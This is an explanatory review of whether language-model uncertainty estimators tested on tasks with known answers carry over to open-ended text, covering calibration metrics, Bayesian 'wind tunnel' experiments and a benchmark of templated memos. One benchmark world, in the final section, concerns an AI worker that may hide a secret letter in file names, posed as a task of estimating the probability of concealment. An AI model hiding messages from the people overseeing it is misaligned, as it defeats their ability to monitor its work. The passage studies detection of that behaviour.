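# Do uncertainty estimators validated on tasks with known answers work on open-ended language?

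## Uncertainty estimators, known answers and what transfer means

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its false sentences tend to read as well as its true ones. An uncertainty estimator is any procedure that gives a model's output a score meant to track how likely the output is to be wrong. Many researchers instead use a confidence score, which is high when uncertainty is low.

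People want such a score because models do useful work but make mistakes that are hard to spot. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Checking every line such a model writes would take up much of the time it saves. With a score that works, a person can check only the risky outputs, or a program can hold back a doubtful answer. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the goal as systems that "know what they don't know". They add that a system is not much use if it always signals doubt, and that it defeats the purpose if it signals none just before it fails.

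Testing whether an uncertainty score works requires known correct answers, which natural text seldom supplies. Even "What is the capital of France?" has several correct replies ("Paris", "It's Paris"). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives harder examples, such as the sentence "She watched the man with binoculars", which has two readings, and a request for a joke, which has any number of good answers. A deeper difficulty is that nobody can observe how uncertain a model should have been (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026, in *Position*). Researchers therefore use a proxy and check whether outputs with high uncertainty are wrong more often. For this they need every output marked right or wrong, and with free text somebody has to make that judgement.

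*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% used an automated judge to decide whether answers were correct, such as a second language model or a count of words shared with a reference answer. Only 23% of those papers checked the judge against human judgments. Ilia and Aziz also had people mark the answers of four small models, ranked seven uncertainty estimators by those marks, and then ranked them again using automated judges. The estimators that ranked highest under human marking dropped the most. On ambiguous questions answered by one of the models, the estimator that ranked first under human marking fell to an average rank of 6.4 out of seven under the poor judges.

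Controlled tasks are therefore appealing, because the way they are built determines the right answer or the exact probability of each answer. Chen and colleagues want every method to pass "unit tests" of this sort, on code that either runs or doesn't and on sums with a fixed result, before anyone applies it to open-ended language (free text for which several outputs may be acceptable and correctness is a matter of judgement). They argue that if a method can't tell right from wrong when the difference is clear, there is no reason to think it can when the difference is unclear. That seems correct, but a method that passes may still fail on open-ended language.

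### Four families of estimator

**Token probabilities.** At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it did write gives the probability of the whole answer. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so many methods average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The score takes almost no extra computation, but it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Companies that sell access to a model also often withhold the token probabilities.

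**Agreement among sampled answers.** The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compares the replies. If the replies all differ, that suggests the model is guessing. Some methods compare the wording of the replies, while semantic entropy first groups them by meaning. Yang and colleagues estimate that some of these methods take 2 to 20 times as much computation as a single answer, or more.

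**Stated confidence** is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. This method works with any model that answers questions, though the reply can be badly wrong. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that gave a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and then put its confidence at 100%. A related method, P(True), asks the model whether its own answer is true and measures the probability of the token "True". Researchers classify P(True) as either stated confidence or a token-probability method.

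**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to predict whether an output is right. It needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples to learn from. Those examples often come from a controlled task, so the task affects what the probe learns as well as how it is tested.

A good result for one of these families is weak evidence for another, because they can mark different questions as most uncertain. Chen and colleagues compared three scores on one set of questions. They took the tenth of the questions that semantic entropy marked as most uncertain and the tenth that P(True) marked. Of all the questions in either group, 8% were in both, compared with about 5% if the two tenths had been picked at random.

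The same paper argues more broadly that agreement and stated confidence measure only how consistent a model is with itself. A model that gives the same false answer every time gets a low uncertainty score. Chen and colleagues call this a confident hallucination, hallucination being the usual word for generated content that is false or lacks support in its source. Such cases make the score less useful for catching errors, though one could argue that it measured the model's belief accurately and the belief was wrong. The field also evaluates scores against correctness, never against belief, which supports Chen and colleagues' criticism. The criticism applies only partly to probes, since their training labels come from outside the model.

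### Calibration, ECE and AUROC on ten answers

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance. For an estimator the condition is that, for every confidence value v it gives out,

P(output is right | confidence = v) = v.

Real datasets usually have too few outputs with exactly the same confidence to measure accuracy at each value, so researchers group outputs with similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin.

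Suppose a model answers ten quiz questions, with these confidences and results:

| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The five highest confidences go in one bin and the five lowest in another. The upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 4 in 5, and the lower bin has a mean confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 2 in 5. The gap is 0.10 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.10, and the model is somewhat overconfident in each.

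AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores order the outputs and ignores the gaps. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. Two right answers have higher confidence than the wrong answer at 0.90, five have higher confidence than the one at 0.54, and all six have higher confidence than each of the last two. So 19 of the 24 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

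Halving every confidence leaves the order the same, so AUROC is still 0.79. But calibration gets much worse, with the gaps growing to 0.35 and 0.15 and the ECE rising to 0.25.

The opposite case, a calibrated scorer that can't rank answers, matters more. A scorer could ignore the answers and always report 0.60, the model's overall success rate. All ten answers would fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE would be zero. Every pair would be tied, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC would be 0.5. This scorer has a better ECE than the informative one, but it doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* shows more generally that the true probability given all the evidence and the base rate given none of it are both calibrated.

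AUROC can also mislead, because a scorer can do well on it without being able to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A scorer that always reported the base rate got an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50, as in the quiz. Another scorer, which reported only how hard each question was, got an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It could flag hard questions, but it would give a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same score.

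Averages can also hide poor calibration in one category. The audit of decision models in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that one multilingual model had an ECE of 0.045 over all its decisions in Portuguese but 0.312 on those in the date-and-time category. Part of the difference arises because ECE is biased upward in small groups.

Errors in judging which answers are correct affect all these figures. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives that if a judge flips verdicts at random with probability p, a true AUROC of A is measured as (1 − 2p)A + p. With one verdict in ten flipped, 0.90 falls to 0.82 and 0.75 to 0.70. Every method looks worse, but their ranking stays the same as long as p is below one half. Errors that correlate with the uncertainty score are more harmful. According to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation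 in Language Models* (2025), they skew the ranking itself, and response length can cause them because it can influence both the judge and the estimator.

### Entropy, divergence and two sources of uncertainty

Two more quantities come up constantly. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p.

Two equally likely answers give an entropy of 1 bit, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.47 bits, and certainty gives zero. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

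KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q).

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero only when they are the same. If the true chances are even and a model assigns 0.9 and 0.1, its divergence from the truth is 0.74 bits. Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, so researchers can estimate it for any text. Measuring error with KL divergence also requires the true probabilities, which nobody has outside a controlled task.

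High entropy can come from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to what the model does not know, or from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the question or the world and would remain even if the model knew more. Shorinwa and colleagues give an example of each. Uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature is aleatoric because weather is partly random. The seventh decimal of the square root of 2 is 5, so uncertainty about it is epistemic, and a model that answers 6 lacks knowledge.

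Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, find this division too crude for language models and trace uncertainty instead to the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the method for choosing tokens from them. The division still matters for transfer, though. A trivia question with one right answer has almost no aleatoric uncertainty, so if a model's replies vary, the likely cause is missing knowledge. Replies to a request for a joke should vary, and Yang and colleagues remark that a model able to tell only one joke would fall short of what many users need. The same measured spread that signals a problem on trivia is therefore desirable for jokes, and an estimator validated on trivia cannot distinguish the two cases.

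### Three kinds of known truth

Controlled tasks differ in what their makers know, and this decides what a test can show.

In tasks with **exact probabilities**, the experimenter generates the data by a known rule, so the correct probability of each outcome can be calculated. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and ten tosses have given seven heads. The probability that the next toss is heads is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.67. A model that gives 0.90 is wrong, even if the next toss is heads. Only tasks of this kind let the experimenter judge whether a single confidence value is too high or too low.

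When a task has **exact answers**, as arithmetic and trivia do, each output is either right or wrong. One sum can't show whether a confidence of 0.70 was well calibrated, so calibration has to be checked over many sums. Grading can still require judgment, because a model may phrase a correct trivia answer differently from the answer key. Ilia and Aziz found that exact matching was among the worst of their automated judges for one model's trivia answers. Two human annotators who graded those answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On ambiguous questions, their kappa was 0.75.

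With **labels fixed by construction**, the experimenter creates the error herself, for example by putting the wrong city in a true sentence or adding an unsupported claim to a summary. The label is certain if the edit did what she intended. But her errors may look quite different from the ones a model makes unprompted, and a detector can do well by picking up traces of the editing.

### Four things that can carry over

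A claim that an uncertainty estimator transfers needs to specify which of its properties transfer, because a method can keep one strength and lose another when it is moved from a controlled task to open-ended text.

The **numerical confidence** carries over if answers given 0.90 confidence on the new text are still right nine times in ten. Anyone who sets a fixed threshold depends on this, but Rudner and Toner stress that nothing guarantees calibration under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to fit or test a method and the data it is later applied to. Their example is a self-driving car that learned to drive in San Francisco and encounters snow in Boston. One remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which rescales a model's raw scores by a single factor without changing its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this method simple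 and often the most effective. But choosing the factor requires labelled examples, which are scarce for open-ended text.

The **ordering of outputs by risk** carries over if wrong outputs still tend to score as more uncertain than right ones. A team with time to read only 50 of 1,000 outputs needs this ordering, but the numbers themselves can be wrong, like the halved confidences in the quiz. AUROC measures the ordering, but Chen and colleagues warn that easy cases dominate the figure, so a method with an AUROC of 0.80 can still assign high confidence to a dangerous error. They prefer to fix the false alarm rate at a very low level, such as under 0.1%, and count how many errors the method still catches.

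The **ordering of methods by quality** carries over if the best estimator on the controlled task is also the best on the new text. Every benchmark that recommends a method assumes something like this. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming problems. How well a method worked depended on the type of task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning first, although two methods based on agreement among samples did best overall. The order can also change with the model. One of the seven estimators that Ilia and Aziz tested scores an answer by how few of the sampled replies contradict it. When people graded the answers to 100 trivia questions, this estimator came last for both Llama models and first for both Qwen models. The exact ranks are uncertain with so few questions, but a change from last to first is hard to explain by noise alone.

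The **internal mechanism** transfers if the same process inside the model produces the score on both the controlled task and the new text. A probe that separates true from false sentences might be detecting something close to truth, or just how familiar a sentence looks. If the true sentences in a task are also the familiar ones, no score on that task can show which one the probe detects. The mechanism matters because a shared mechanism is the best reason to expect an estimator to work in untested situations.

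None of these guarantees the others. Every method can get worse on new text while their ranking stays the same, and a direction in a model's activations can still track truth when the threshold fitted to it no longer works.

Most of the existing evidence comes from tasks with short answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods were made for short outputs and do not generalise well to long ones, and proposes splitting a long response into claims and scoring each claim. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) likewise attributes the strong results of recent methods to experiments that restricted models to short or constrained answers. Yang and colleagues, who surveyed work up to May 2025, found that researchers usually test on trivia that a word or short phrase can answer, and often assume that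 there is one right reply, as with "Who won Super Bowl XX?". They say it is unclear whether such results offer any insight into chat or customer care.

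## Small transformers compared with exact Bayesian posteriors

When a controlled task has exact probabilities, the experimenter can calculate them with Bayes' rule. The experimenter multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Statisticians call the result the posterior. The 0.67 for a coin that had shown seven heads in ten tosses came from such a posterior.

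Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built several tasks in which a formula gives the exact posterior and there are far too many hypotheses for a network to memorise. They called these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" and trained small transformers on them. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The ones in this study had under three million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while today's large models have billions.

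### Twenty symbols and four bits

In the bijection task, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. The network sees the pairs one at a time and has to predict the output for each new input. The revealed pairs rule out the outputs already used and leave the others equally likely, so after m pairs each unused output has probability 1/(20 − m), and the correct entropy is log₂(20 − m) bits.

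| Pairs revealed | Outputs left | Correct probability of each | Correct entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.05 | 4.32 bits |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0625 | 4 bits |
| 12 | 8 | 0.125 | 3 bits |
| 18 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

About 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such rules exist and every sequence uses a fresh one, so recalling old sequences is no help.

Ordinary training pushes a network towards these probabilities. Its loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true output. If the correct probabilities are p and the network's are q, the average loss is

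H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The network can't change the first term, so its loss is lowest when q equals p. With 16 outputs left, a perfect network has an average loss of 4 bits, and any other network has a higher loss. A real network may fall short of this ideal.

On 2,000 new rules, the transformer's entropy differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. A network can have the correct entropy but the wrong probabilities. For example, if it gave 1/16 to each of 16 outputs, some of them already used, its entropy would still be 4 bits. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence, which was about 0.0012 bits. A network of the same size without attention, which transformers use to draw information from earlier tokens, had an entropy error of 1.85 bits.

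The second main task uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among five hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The network receives the probabilities that govern the process and must revise its estimate of the hidden state after every symbol. At 20 steps, the length used in training, the entropy error was 0.000075 bits and the KL divergence was about 0.00016 bits. The entropy error grew smoothly to 0.029 bits at 50 steps, which suggests that the network had learned a general procedure. However, the fit depends on tuning. In the same paper's comparison of architectures, another transformer of nearly the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on this task, about 650 times the 0.000075 bits reported above.

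Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) found similar agreement on a simple task in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* They trained a small transformer on sequences of ones and zeros, had it continue a sequence many times, and inferred the underlying rates of ones from the continuations. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, the inferred rates closely followed the correct posterior. The researchers also warn that different posteriors can lead to the same prediction. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both have a 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss and an entropy of 1 bit, but ten more tosses would change the forecast only for the unknown coin. The entropy of the next prediction therefore doesn't show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric, as with the fair coin, or partly epistemic, as with the unknown one.

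### An entropy axis in trained language models

Natural text has no known posterior, so the researchers checked ordinary language models for an internal pattern they had found in the wind-tunnel networks. Each token in a transformer has value vectors, lists of numbers that carry the information that attention passes on. In the wind-tunnel networks, the last layer's value vectors lay close to a single line or curve, with uncertain predictions at one end and confident ones at the other. The direction in which the vectors varied most (the first principal component) accounted for 84–90% of their variation.

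The second paper of the series analyses how training produces this arrangement. In the third, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, searched for it in nine trained language models, among them Pythia, Phi-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Their abstract reports that prompts from a single domain, such as mathematics, collapse the value vectors into the low-dimensional shape known from the wind tunnels. Their detailed results for three models are less uniform:

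| Model | Variation along the two main directions, mixed prompts | The same, mathematics only | Correlation of the main axis with entropy, mixed prompts | The same, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Phi-2 | 60.6% | 63.5% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 73.6% | 0.59 | 0.51 |

(The correlations are rank correlations with the sign left out, because the direction of a principal component is arbitrary.)

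Only Llama shows a clear collapse here. Pythia-410M had almost no room for one, and Phi-2 barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the effect depends on the model. They found large jumps in Pythia-12B and Mistral-7B, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share rose from 21% to only 48%. The figures are also uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere puts the mixed-prompt share at about 33% for Llama and 34% for Phi-2. Mathematical prompts also share a narrow vocabulary, which Agarwal and colleagues concede could cause part of the collapse.

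For uncertainty estimation, the correlations matter more than the collapse. They are weak in Pythia and Phi-2, and weaker still on mathematics. They also measure agreement with the model's own next-token entropy rather than with its errors. Anyone with access to a model's value vectors can run the model to the end and compute that entropy exactly from the token probabilities, so the axis provides only a noisy estimate of it.

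### Sentiment labels with a computed posterior

The same paper includes one test with ordinary words and a known posterior. Each prompt gives up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", and then a new word to label. Let θ be the probability that a word is positive, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. The chance of seeing the label "positive" is

0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ).

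One positive example raises the expected value of θ from 0.50 to 0.63, and eight positive examples raise it to 0.89.

In four of the five models tested, position along the main axis tracked the computed entropy, with rank correlations from about 0.65 to 0.80, and shifted as examples accumulated. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, the correlation was 0.03. The average gap between a model's entropy and the computed entropy ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

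These gaps are large, though Agarwal and colleagues emphasize the trend more than their size. The entropy of a choice between two labels is at most 1 bit, and it is still about 0.5 bits even after eight positive examples in a row. Always answering 0.75 bits, whatever the prompt, would therefore never be off by more than about 0.25 bits. Of the five models, only Qwen had an average error below that.

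The computed posterior is also a doubtful standard. The formula counts labels and ignores the words, yet 70% of the labels matched the real sentiment of their words. A reader who knows English therefore has good reason to be surer about "happy" than the formula allows. In one control experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples, expecting this to remove the evidence, and movement along the axis largely stopped. But shuffling doesn't change the computed posterior, which depends only on the numbers of positive and negative labels, so the models were apparently responding to something the formula leaves out.

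### Removing the axis from Pythia-410M

A correlation can't show whether a model uses the axis to make its predictions. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues removed it. If u is a vector of length one along the axis, they replaced each value vector v with

v′ = v − (v·u)u,

which deletes the part of v that lies along u and leaves the rest alone. They did this at five layers of Pythia-410M at once, in the sentiment test.

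Subtracting the component along u reduced the correlation between the axis and the model's entropy from 0.27 to 0.07, which was nearly guaranteed because the subtraction sets that component to zero. It is more informative that the model's predictions hardly changed. Their error and their correlation with the computed posterior moved by less than 1%. Deleting a random direction instead left the geometry in place and slightly improved calibration. The researchers conclude that the axis reflects the inference but does not perform it. The information about uncertainty is probably spread over many directions.

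The axis could still be an accurate readout of uncertainty even if the model doesn't need it to make predictions. But someone has to check it against the model's actual uncertainty, and check again when conditions change. In Pythia, the reading could be erased while the predictions stayed the same, so a change in the reading doesn't necessarily mean a change in the model's uncertainty. Probes for truth have the same problem.

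One straight axis may also not be enough. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve and studied how its activations encoded the curve's mean and spread. The activations lay on curved surfaces, and a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further from those two. If uncertainty about ordinary text has a similar shape, an axis fitted to one set of prompts could be inaccurate on another.

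### Choosing between kinds of rule

In the first wind tunnels, the type of rule was fixed and the network only had to work out the details. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, July 2026) made the type uncertain too. In one task, half of the sequences follow an arbitrary bijection on the numbers 0 to 15, and the other half follow a rotation, which adds a fixed number and wraps around after 15.

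Suppose the first pair is 3 → 8 and the second is 10 → 15. Both fit "add 5". If the mapping is a rotation, the first pair determines the second, while under an arbitrary bijection the second pair has a probability of 1/15. The odds are now 15 to 1 in favor of a rotation, a probability of about 94%. A third pair that fits raises this to 99.5%.

The researchers trained networks on two versions of several such rules. One version used the numbers themselves as tokens, and the other replaced them with arbitrary symbols that were reassigned in every sequence. The table gives the average entropy error in bits.

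| Rule to tell apart from an arbitrary bijection | Number tokens | Relabelled symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation: add c | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication by c | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Involution: symbols swap in pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Multiply by a, then add b | 1.11 | no result given |

Involutions need no arithmetic, because a network can check by matching symbols that if 3 goes to 8, then 8 goes to 3. Rotations do need arithmetic, and relabelling the symbols ruined the result for them, even though each sequence began with a key to the symbols' order. A network over 100 times larger, with 316 million parameters, still had an error of 1.17 bits. When the researchers used the same relabelling for every sequence, the error dropped to 0.009 bits. So the networks could do arithmetic on arbitrary symbols as long as the symbols kept their meaning, but they never learned to look up the meaning and then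 calculate with it. They also failed on plain numbers when multiplication and addition were combined, though the researchers did not try every training method that had helped with rotations.

A network with 25 million parameters, trained on number tokens, had an error of 0.008 bits on rotations but 1.42 bits on relabelled symbols, although the correct probabilities were the same in both cases. It lost its near-perfect calibration when the notation changed, which is a far smaller step than moving from number puzzles to open-ended language. Large language models train on much more varied data and might handle such changes better, but the wind tunnel results give no evidence that they do.

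Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution task, as a text prompt, to five commercial models from 2024 and 2025. All five became more certain as evidence came in, but they were much further from the correct entropy than the small network trained for the task. GPT-4o, which the researchers rate the best of the five, had an error of 0.60 bits, compared with 0.011 for the small network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly lower entropy error, 0.55 bits, but its implied probability that the rule was an involution was off by 0.50 on average, about what a model would get if it couldn't tell the two kinds of rule apart.

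The researchers call the figure of 55 directional, not exact. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they divided the remaining probability evenly among the other possible answers. They had no probabilities for Claude or Gemini, so they estimated them by counting 20 sampled answers at each position. They used 100 sequences, or 50 for Claude. The small network, by contrast, had trained on exactly this kind of sequence, and they could read all its probabilities directly.

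The comparison also favored the small network, which had learned in training that half of the functions were involutions. The prompts for commercial models described the function as a bijection but did not give this proportion, so those models had no reason to start from 50%. Some of the gap therefore reflects missing information rather than poor calibration.

### From shared geometry to natural text

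Agarwal and colleagues convincingly describe the wind tunnels as a lower bound, proof that transformers can carry out exact Bayesian inference when the problem is well specified. There is much less support for the further suggestion that similar geometry in large models points to similar inference on ordinary text. The geometry varies from model to model, the predictions hold up when it is removed, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the low-dimensional value vectors but doesn't show the matching behaviour in the sentiment test.

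Older evidence also counts against the suggestion. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested a property that every Bayesian forecaster of such data must have. If the forecast for heads is now 60%, and the forecaster simulates further tosses from its own predictions, its later forecasts must still average 60%. On coin tosses, most of the models passed this test on short runs, with GPT-4 the main exception, but the models generally failed on longer runs. The GPT models also failed when sentences replaced the numbers.

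A language model that passed every such test would predict text perfectly, but it would not necessarily judge truth well. In the loss formula, p is the probability distribution of the next token in the training data. In the bijection task that token is the right answer by construction, but on the web it is whatever people tend to write, so if most writers repeat a popular mistake, a perfect predictor gives the mistake a high probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes a more hopeful argument. Its theory predicts that models trained only to predict the next token will be calibrated on the meaning of their answers, provided they can predict how those answers will be distributed. This prediction does not extend to models after reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to turn them into assistants.

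No independent group appears to have replicated the wind tunnels or the entropy axis. The 2026 follow-up shares two of its three authors with the original series, and its code is planned for release but not yet available. The closest independent work looks for related structures. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B's activations on web text for places that encode a mixture of hidden possibilities. Of 13 candidates, 5 passed at least one version of the main test. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary because there is no known posterior to check the candidates against.

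*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) supplies the missing posterior by generating text with a known hidden variable. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. Because Jerpelea controlled the switching and could compute the writing model's token probabilities, he or she could calculate the exact posterior over the eight directions at every token. A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone, and a linear probe on its activations explained 49% of the variation in that posterior. The probe picked the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

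This is good evidence that a transformer can track a hidden variable in something close to prose, though far less exactly than in the bijection task. Much of the score came from recognising the current direction rather than from learning how the directions follow one another. A second network, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, still picked the right one 52% of the time on the same documents. The posterior covers only which direction was active when the text was written, so it gives no probability that a sentence in the text is true. That would require text describing a situation whose chances somebody can calculate.

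## Written cases with exact outcome probabilities

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated three small worlds and turned each case into a short memo. Each memo describes a manuscript under peer review, a company that may default on its debts within a year, or an AI worker that may have hidden a secret in a file name. A model has to give the probability of acceptance, default or concealment, and the researchers can calculate the correct probability for every memo.

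### From hidden factors to a probability

In the peer-review world, each manuscript has eight qualities, such as novelty and technical validity. A program draws a level from 0 to 2 for each quality, using probabilities that the researchers chose. A fixed rule then weights the levels according to the type of paper, adds them up, and adds a random adjustment that is never included in the memo. The committee accepts the paper if the total reaches 11.5, unless the paper has a serious validity flaw. The memo includes only some of the qualities, so many manuscripts can produce the same memo. The correct probability of acceptance is the share of those manuscripts that the rule accepts, weighted by how likely each one is.

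In a simple two-factor example of the calculation, a company defaults only if its cash flow is weak and a large debt falls due this year.

| Cash flow | Large debt due | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | 0.3 | Default |
| Weak | No | 0.1 | No default |
| Strong | Yes | 0.2 | No default |
| Strong | No | 0.4 | No default |

Suppose the memo shows only the cash flow. Two rows match a memo with weak cash flow, and their probabilities add up to 0.4. Default accounts for 0.3 of that 0.4, so the probability of default given weak cash flow is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Given strong cash flow, the probability of default is zero.

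The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach with the information in the memo. The best predictor here predicts default whenever cash flow is weak. It is wrong only about companies with weak cash flow and no large debt due, which gives a Bayes error of 0.10. If the memo showed the debt instead of the cash flow, the probability of default for a company with a large debt due would be 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and the Bayes error would be 0.20. Dai and colleagues also set the difficulty by choosing what information to hide. In the credit world, hiding two of the eight factors raises the Bayes error from 0.026 to 0.167.

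The concealment world has a simpler formula. An AI worker files each report under a name with 16 random letters. Half the time, it replaces one of them with a secret letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. In one memo, the secret letter is one of the eight letters from a to h, and the file name has an h at the relevant position. The probability of an h there is 1/8 if the worker hid a letter and 1/26 if it did not. Since the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the odds that it hid a letter are 26 to 8, which gives a probability of 26/34, or about 0.765.

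### When prose keeps the probability

These calculations concern factors, and they apply to a written memo only under two conditions. The wording may depend only on the attributes that the memo is meant to show, apart from variation that has nothing to do with the case. A reader must also be able to recover each of those attributes from the text. Dai and colleagues prove that in this case

P(outcome | text) = P(outcome | visible attributes).

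Fixed templates meet both conditions. "The technical argument is sound" always stands for the top level of validity and for nothing else.

Human writers can reveal more about the outcome than the stated facts do, or describe those facts too vaguely, and either changes the correct probability. Suppose a company has weak cash flow and a default probability of 0.75, and analysts mention a large debt only when there is one. A memo that mentions no debt then implies that none is due, so the correct probability drops to zero, even though the memo lists the same cash flow. Tone can also leak information if analysts who have seen a debt write more gloomily. If analysts use a vague word such as "uneven" for every company's cash flow, readers can't tell the weak companies from the strong ones, and the correct probability for all of them is the overall default rate, 0.30.

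Someone who knew the analysts' habits exactly could still calculate the probabilities, but nobody knows the habits of real analysts or of a language model that writes freely. ProbabilityBench therefore leaves out style, omission and ambiguity, though readers learn a great deal from them in ordinary prose. Dai and colleagues suggest richer prose for future work.

### Sixteen models and 25 examples

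Eight of the 16 models compared are decision models, a new type that writes no text. The user supplies a description and a question with fixed answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. One is Jev, from TypeSafe AI. The other eight models are ordinary language models that write a probability when asked. Each model received 25 memos with their outcomes as examples and then 900 new memos per world. Every memo also contained eight irrelevant details, such as a page count, which the model had to learn to ignore.

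The score was the average KL divergence from the exact probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest score in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Both cost far more than the decision models, which produced 10 of the 14 results for which no rival was both cheaper and more accurate. Dai and colleagues compared averages over three runs and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. The ranking also depends on how they handled extreme answers. A model that gives zero probability to something possible has an infinite KL divergence, so they moved all answers into the range from 0.001 to 0.999. This changed 1,149 of 42,300 answers, 731 of them from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

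More examples did not always help. In peer review, Jev's divergence fell from 0.248 nats without examples to 0.203 with 50 (a nat is 1.44 bits), while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Always predicting the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would give a divergence of about 0.36, so Luna with 50 examples did worse on average than this constant prediction. Both models improved on credit risk, Jev more than Luna. In the concealment world, Jev hardly changed and Luna did best without examples.

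A well-calibrated model can have a high divergence, because the exact probabilities assume complete knowledge of the world's rule. The concealment memos omit which position in the file name matters, so a sensible reader without examples would answer 0.5 every time and have a divergence of 0.47 nats. ProbabilityBench compares a model with a forecaster who already knows the rules, whereas the wind tunnels compared a network with the best inference from the data it had seen.

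A low divergence is good evidence that a model can combine listed facts and past outcomes into nearly the right probability, at least in templated text. It is weak evidence about real peer review or lending, because the researchers made up the rules. Even a model that gave accurate probabilities for real committees' decisions could score badly. The task also differs from checking open-ended language, where the user needs the probability that the model's own text is wrong.

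Measuring accuracy alone would have missed much of this. In one trial, Luna worked as a coding agent and wrote a program from 50 concealment memos. The program found the position rule and reached the best possible expected accuracy, 98.1%, but it gave every match a probability of 1.0, although the correct probability was 26/27, or about 0.96.

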